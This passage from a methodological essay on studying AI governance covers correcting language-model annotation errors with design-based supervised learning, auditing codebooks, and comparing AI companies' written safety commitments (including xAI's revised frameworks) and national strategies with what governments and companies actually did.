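This is good evidence that a disagreement with a human coder is not always the model's error, but weaker evidence that models can replace people. The students had no training or practice round, and Nakamura and colleagues concede that a trained team would probably have set a higher standard. A model can also agree with human coders as often as they agree with each other and still produce different results. Suppose 20 documents are ambiguous and each human coder marks a random half of them "yes". Two people will agree on about ten. A model that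 marks all 20 "yes" will also agree with each person on ten, but it will count 20 documents where a person counts ten. A systematic lean like this badly distorts a comparison without lowering the agreement figure.

Baumann and colleagues' results suggest the same. They had removed the texts on which coders disagreed, so ambiguity can explain only part of the wrong conclusions they found.

Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, offer a way to find out who is at fault in a given project. Their audit has five steps:

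1. Find the categories on which the model does worst.
2. See which categories it confuses with which.
3. Read five to ten of the affected documents for each pattern and decide where the problem lies.
4. Rewrite the codebook only where its wording is at fault.
5. Test the new version on documents that played no part in the earlier steps.

In the third step, the source of an error may be the model, the codebook or the human label. Sometimes none of them is at fault because the concept doesn't settle the case, and the researcher has to make a new decision about what to measure. Tai and Li applied the audit to a codebook on political violence in Pakistan and another on how politicians claim credit for EU summits. For both codebooks, rewriting the faulty rules reduced the targeted errors on new documents, although some changes helped one model and not another.

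The EU codebook also shows how much a written codebook can leave out. Its original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. A model, like the independent coders, has only the published text. Faveri and Bhasin's codebook for national AI strategies has no rules for borderline cases, so it would give a model even less guidance.

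The audit would probably give a different result for the MIT project's governance-failure category, where the definition already looks clear and the model seems to cause the errors. Rewriting the definition again may not help, and the researchers would do better to change the model or correct the estimate.

Some documents remain ambiguous even with a good codebook. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range, calculated by counting all ambiguous documents first as "no" and then as "yes". If 50 of 100 strategies clearly promise binding rules, 30 clearly don't and 20 could go either way, the share is between 50 and 70 per cent. If the range for a later period were 60 to 75 per cent, a researcher could not tell whether the share had risen or fallen.

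### Correcting the estimate with a random sample

The correction $p = (q - f)/(s - f)$ requires error rates that are the same in every group, or a separate estimate for each. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced design-based supervised learning, which avoids that requirement, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. In their simulation with 90 per cent accurate labels, 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the uncorrected labels contained the true value only 40 per cent of the time.

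The researcher first has a model code every document. Then experts code a random sample by hand, and the researcher records the probability with which each document could enter the sample. Finally, the researcher replaces each document's code with a corrected value:

$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat{g}_i)$$

Here $\hat{g}_i$ is a prediction of the expert's code for document $i$, $Y_i$ is the expert's actual code, $R_i$ is 1 if the document is in the sample and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is its probability of being sampled. In the simplest version, $\hat{g}_i$ is the language model's code. In the full version, a second statistical model predicts the expert's code from the language model's code and other facts about the document. The researcher trains this second model on documents other than the one whose code it predicts, so that it can't memorise the answer.

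With the error rates from the earlier example, take 1,000 American documents, of which 400 truly cover the risk. The language model reports 560. Experts code 100 chosen at random, so $\pi_i$ is 0.1 and each error in the sample stands for ten in the whole collection. If the sample is typical, the experts will find 18 false positives and 2 missed documents. A false positive gets the value $1 + 10 \times (0 - 1) = -9$, and a missed document gets $0 + 10 \times (1 - 0) = 10$. Such values make no sense for a single document, but they add up correctly:

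$$560 + 10 \times (2 - 18) = 400$$

The corrected share is 40 per cent. The correction requires no assumptions about the model's errors. They can be lopsided to any degree, and can differ between countries or years, as long as the sample is random and large enough in each group. Better model labels only make the result more precise. In this example, the standard error is about 4.2 percentage points, compared with 4.9 using the 100 expert codes alone.

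Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. They used one, labelled by GPT-3, to study which legislators propose bills on the economy. The corrected results had 14 per cent less error than results from hand-coded bills alone, and 31 per cent less when GPT-3 received five examples. In a dataset on misinformation, labels from a model with 78 per cent accuracy gave estimates of the share of misinformation that were off by 9 percentage points on average, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true share less than 1 per cent of the time. Correcting the estimates with 100 expert labels raised that figure to 96 per cent.

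The method corrects a model's codes towards the experts' codes, so it can't fix a bad definition. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) points out that if a codebook leaves part of a concept undefined, experts who follow it faithfully will be wrong too, and neither a correction nor a more accurate model will help. Researchers therefore have to audit the codebook first.

### What the correction costs

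Baumann and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning and a related method, confidence-driven inference, which has humans code more of the documents that the model is likely to get wrong. Without a correction, mixing human and model labels produced false differences 30 to 38 per cent of the time. Confidence-driven inference reduced this to about the intended 5 per cent with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it a lot. But the share of real differences that the analysis missed rose by up to 60 percentage points.

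They describe the wider confidence intervals after correction as an unavoidable trade-off rather than a flaw. Uncorrected labels make the results look more precise than they are, because the analysis treats thousands of model codes as if they were facts. The wider intervals reflect what the hand-coded sample can establish, and small differences no longer stand out.

Missed differences matter more in convergence studies than in most others, because a researcher may mistake a non-significant difference between the EU and the US in 2025 for convergence when the sample was too small to detect a gap. Suppose experts code 50 documents from each jurisdiction at each of two dates, 200 in all, and the model has the error rates used above. If the true gap fell from 40 points to 26, the estimated change would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and the test would fail to detect the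 change roughly three times out of four. Reporting the estimated gap and its confidence interval at each date would at least keep readers from mistaking weak evidence for similarity.

Baumann and colleagues also found that using human labels alone often worked best. With 100 human labels, false differences appeared about 10 per cent of the time. With 1,000, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20 per cent, lower on average than with any method that used a model. Egami and colleagues, however, found that the corrected estimates were more precise than human labels alone. The gain was modest and depends on good model labels, so it could disappear with weaker models or harder tasks.

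A team that can hand-code 100 documents can hand-code all 74 of Faveri and Bhasin's national strategies or all twelve company frameworks, so it doesn't need a correction. Correction is more useful for AGORA, which has about a thousand documents, or for paragraphs in long laws. If the MIT and CSET team drew the documents for its spot checks at random within each country and period, and recorded each document's probability of selection, it could also use those documents for the correction. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists free R and Python packages for the calculations.

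### Imperfect experts, or none

Several papers from 2026 propose ways to reduce the hand-coding needed to correct model errors. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that researchers get more out of the same hand-coded sample if they keep the model's probabilities instead of rounding them to yes or no. A document given a 55 per cent probability of containing a duty then counts differently from one given 99 per cent.

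*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) presents a method that allows for mistakes by human coders. Ordinary coders label a random sample of documents, and an expert labels a random part of that sample, chosen so that documents the coders disagree on are more likely to be included. The researcher uses the expert's labels to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the model's. In simulations and a test on Wikipedia comments, this gave 10 to 17 per cent less error than using the expert's labels alone. The method would suit research on AI governance well, because researchers can afford student coders more easily than lawyers who know both EU and Chinese AI law.

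Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, present a method that needs no human labels. They combine three or more models and estimate each one's error rates from the pattern of agreement between them. This requires the models' errors to be independent after accounting for the true label and measurable features of the text, such as its difficulty. That is a demanding requirement because different companies train their models on much of the same text. If three models all label a routine paragraph about a new committee as a warning of governance failure, the method could treat their shared error as the correct label. Egami and Shin provide checks for this when there are more than three models, and suggest adding expert labels where available.

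## Checking texts against what governments and companies do

Correcting a language model's labels brings them closer to what experts would have coded, but the experts have read only the documents. If two governments both promise an AI safety institute and one never sets it up, their policies differ even though their strategies match. Researchers have to compare documents with conduct to find out how often this happens. That takes longer than coding text, and the evidence of conduct usually comes from other documents.

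### Sixteen companies with the same commitments

The White House secured eight voluntary commitments on AI from fifteen companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all sixteen had done by the end of 2024. The companies had agreed to almost the same text, so their commitments would have scored as nearly identical on any measure of wording.

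The team turned the commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, which produced 480 scores. A company got a point if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 19.5 points. OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3 per cent, and Apple had the lowest, 13.3 per cent.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The abstract gives an average score of 17 per cent and the results section gives 22.9. The higher figure can't be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five met all three indicators. The sixteen companies therefore earned at most 10 of the 48 possible points, or 20.8 per cent. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34.4 per cent.

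The highest average, 92.2 per cent, was for watermarks and other ways of marking AI-generated sound and images. This average overstates the companies' performance, because those without audio or image models automatically got all four points. Those four points are 13.3 per cent of the 30 available, which equals Apple's entire score.

Two members of the team independently scored everything and agreed on 75.6 per cent of the scores. If each gave a point about 53 per cent of the time, they would have agreed on about half by chance, so kappa would be roughly 0.51. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments, such as "advancing privacy". Vague commitments are hard to code in texts too, but here it is also unclear what would count as keeping them.

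The scores measure what companies disclosed, which is only part of what they did. Most of the commitments didn't require a company to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it detects insider threats. A zero can mean that a company acted but didn't say so publicly. The scores can also be too high. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

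Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of eight of the sixteen companies. Across these eight, the two sets of published scores have a correlation of 0.85 (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.35 to 0.97). This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use framework scores as a guide to conduct. However, companies score higher in both studies for documenting what they do, so a company that writes a lot would do well in both even if it did little else. Wang and colleagues also used safety frameworks as part of their evidence.

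### xAI and Grok 4

In February 2025, xAI published a draft safety framework with specific capability thresholds. It then missed its deadline for the final version, according to a TechCrunch article quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. In July it released Grok 4 without a system card, the report on capabilities and safety tests that leading developers usually publish with a new model. Stelling and colleagues cite this as a failure to keep the commitment in xAI's framework to share evaluation results.

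xAI may have done more than it disclosed. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reports that Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the tests were adequate or whether they called for more safeguards.

xAI removed the draft's thresholds from the final framework, published in August. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's results on tests of cyber capabilities exceeded those thresholds. A company's conduct can therefore match its framework because the company changed the framework. A researcher who compared Grok 4 with the August version alone would find no threshold crossed.

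Drew writes in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI also broke the August version of its safety policy within weeks, when it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. AI Lab Watch had pointed out the violation.

### Which version was in force?

Before checking whether a company kept a commitment, a researcher has to know which commitment applied at the time. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. For each material change, Zhu asked whether a reader could learn from the company's account of the revision that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

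Companies did not clearly announce 64 per cent of the changes. Excluding changes they mentioned only vaguely, the figure is 30 per cent. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were less likely to announce weakenings clearly than strengthenings. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

These figures are less certain than they look because a model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed about a third of the rows individually, and no second person coded independently. The rules also count a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another, which raises the share of weakenings. The study still shows why it is useful to save dated copies of frameworks. Companies replaced nine files with changed text under the same web address or version label, so two researchers could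 cite the same version but have read different commitments.

### Evidence under the new laws

A California law, SB 53, covers part of this checking. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that certain developers must post a framework and, before they release a new frontier model, a report.

xAI (2025) states in its framework of December 2025 that the document complies with this law. In July 2026, the company, by then trading as SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that it may have broken SB 53 by failing to publish transparency reports alongside the model, as Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports. A model card for Grok 4.5 does exist, and SpaceXAI describes its primary purpose as detailing the model's capabilities. Whether that meets the law depends on when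 the company published it and what it covers, and a watchdog's allegation is not a ruling.

A company can also comply with a disclosure law without disclosing much. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish information about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that, in the first disclosures, OpenAI posted a short document with high-level descriptions and Google posted a similarly brief statement covering all its generative AI services.

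Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must send each update of their framework to the AI Office. This helps the regulator more than it helps outside researchers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that external assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because public information is scarce and there are no standardised audits.

### What political scientists learned from election pledges

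Political scientists have for decades compared the promises in election programmes with what parties went on to do. The largest comparison, *The Fulfillment of Parties’ Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017), covers more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries. The accepted manuscript, which covers slightly fewer pledges, describes the method and results in detail.

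The researchers first pick out the pledges. A statement counts only if it commits the party to an action or outcome that someone could later check. "We will ensure that our government shows respect for families" sounds firm but doesn't count, because no one could check it. The researchers then look for evidence in laws, decrees, budgets and other sources, and classify each pledge as fully, partially or not fulfilled.

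Thomson and colleagues tested the reliability of both steps. Nine coders read part of a Canadian manifesto and found 99 pledges between them. On average, two coders both picked 74 per cent of these. In the second test, seven researchers judged whether parties had kept 40 pledges, and pairs agreed 93 per cent of the time. But they all worked from evidence that each country's specialist had collected, so the test shows that people draw the same conclusion from the same evidence but did not check whether they would have found the same evidence.

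Parties that entered government fulfilled 59 per cent of their pledges (5,044 of 8,547) at least partially. The rate was 86 per cent in Britain, where one party governed alone throughout, and lower in most countries with coalitions. It was 89 per cent for pledges to keep things as they were, and excluding these lowers the overall rate to 56 per cent.

In Germany, governments also at least partially fulfilled 45 per cent of the opposition parties' pledges, in some cases because a governing party had promised the same thing or because any government would have done it. The existence of a promised policy is therefore weak evidence that the promise caused it.

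Even fairly reliable governments can turn identical promises into different policies. Suppose two governments publish the same list of pledges and each independently keeps 59 per cent of them. Then 35 per cent of the pledges ($0.59^2$) would be kept by both governments and 83 per cent by at least one, so the two would share only 42 per cent of the measures that either carried out. The real overlap would probably be larger, because both would tend to keep the easy promises.

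### Applying the method to AI strategies

A researcher could treat a national AI strategy in the same way. These invented sentences show what would qualify:

| Sentence in a strategy | Testable? | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| We will become a global leader in AI | No, unless it names a ranking | – |
| We will fund 500 doctoral places by 2028 | Yes | Budgets and university records |
| We will introduce an AI bill next year | Yes | Parliamentary records |
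| We will continue to fund the national AI institute | Yes, but it promises no change | Budgets |

Many of the most common themes in Faveri and Bhasin's count, such as becoming an AI leader, would be too vague to test as they stand. The share of a strategy's commitments that can be tested would also be worth reporting, because a government that makes only vague commitments can't be shown to have broken them.

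A strategy from 2025 will have more unfinished tasks than one from 2019, so a researcher should compare strategies at the same age, for example three years after publication. To separate the strategy's effect from what would have happened anyway, the researcher could look for the same measures in similar countries that hadn't promised them, much as the German opposition's pledges provide a baseline.

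Reporting of serious AI incidents shows the gap between what governments announce and what they do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds eight provisions across the twenty jurisdictions that give a public authority a role in such reporting. Six of them commit a government to a system that doesn't yet operate, such as the reporting channel promised in Kenya's national strategy. Under the two already in operation, public bodies report to another part of the same state. Many of these promises are recent, so it is too early to call them broken.

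### Coding duties and institutions instead of wording

The map of middle powers, which are jurisdictions that matter in AI but have no developer of the most capable models, goes beyond wording in another way, by coding individual legal provisions. Between June and July 2026, five researchers found 382 relevant provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. For each provision, they recorded details such as who has to act, how strong the obligation is and whether the document is binding. They also recorded 144 public bodies and their powers.

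The provisions cover four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a completed search found nothing in an area, the team recorded a confirmed absence, which separates a real zero from a document that nobody had checked. How similar the jurisdictions look depends on how much a researcher asks of them:

| What the jurisdiction has | Jurisdictions out of twenty |
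|---|---|
| A provision in at least one area | 19 |
| Provisions in at least three areas | 15 |
| Provisions in all four areas | 11 |
| Any binding provision | 10 |
| More than one provision in every area | 5 |

The eleven jurisdictions that cover all four areas include France and Germany, which get part of their coverage from EU law. The other nine cover all four with their own documents. The EU is also one of the twenty jurisdictions, so its AI Act counts three times. The fifteen jurisdictions include Chile, which has only a bill. Two Chilean experts expected that bill to go no further in its present form.

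Only 85 of the 382 provisions are binding, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Half of the 20 jurisdictions have binding provisions, which is the widest possible spread for a yes/no measure. Even laws that look alike differ in their details. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. South Korea's threshold is ten times as high, and a model must also meet two other conditions. A model between the two thresholds could fall under the EU's extra duties but not South Korea's.

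Institutions are also more alike in function than in power. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

This is better evidence about commitments than a count of themes, but the team built its categories partly from the AI Act, which makes it easier for the EU to score well. The map also covers only one date, so it can't show convergence. It still codes documents, and the team acknowledges that it didn't observe whether anyone files the required reports or whether authorities respond to them.

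### When the text is enough

Documents can matter even if nobody measures conduct, because people act on them. This can be true of non-binding documents too, which a study limited to binding law would miss. The middle-powers map shows no binding provisions for Japan, but a Japanese expert told the team that ministry guidance is understood to mean "obey". In Chile, industry at first resisted a recommendation from the consumer agency, yet chatbots on commercial websites now identify themselves as AI.

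Some texts also create duties directly. Under SB 53, replacing "will" with "may" in a framework can change what a company legally has to do. Written promises also give critics a standard to judge a company by. Stelling and colleagues could fault xAI for Grok 4's missing model card because xAI had put a commitment in writing.

Drafters also use texts as templates, though a template can spread without its rules taking effect. One of the Chilean experts described the government's version of the AI bill as closely modelled on the EU's AI Act. The shared wording is evidence of European influence on Chilean drafting, even if the bill never passes.

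Text alone can therefore support claims about what governments announce as priorities, whose wording they borrow and, for documents with legal force, what duties they impose. It can't show that governments enforce their rules in the same way or that companies run equally thorough tests. The written commitments of the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments had converged completely, but the companies' scores for documented action still differed by up to 70 points.
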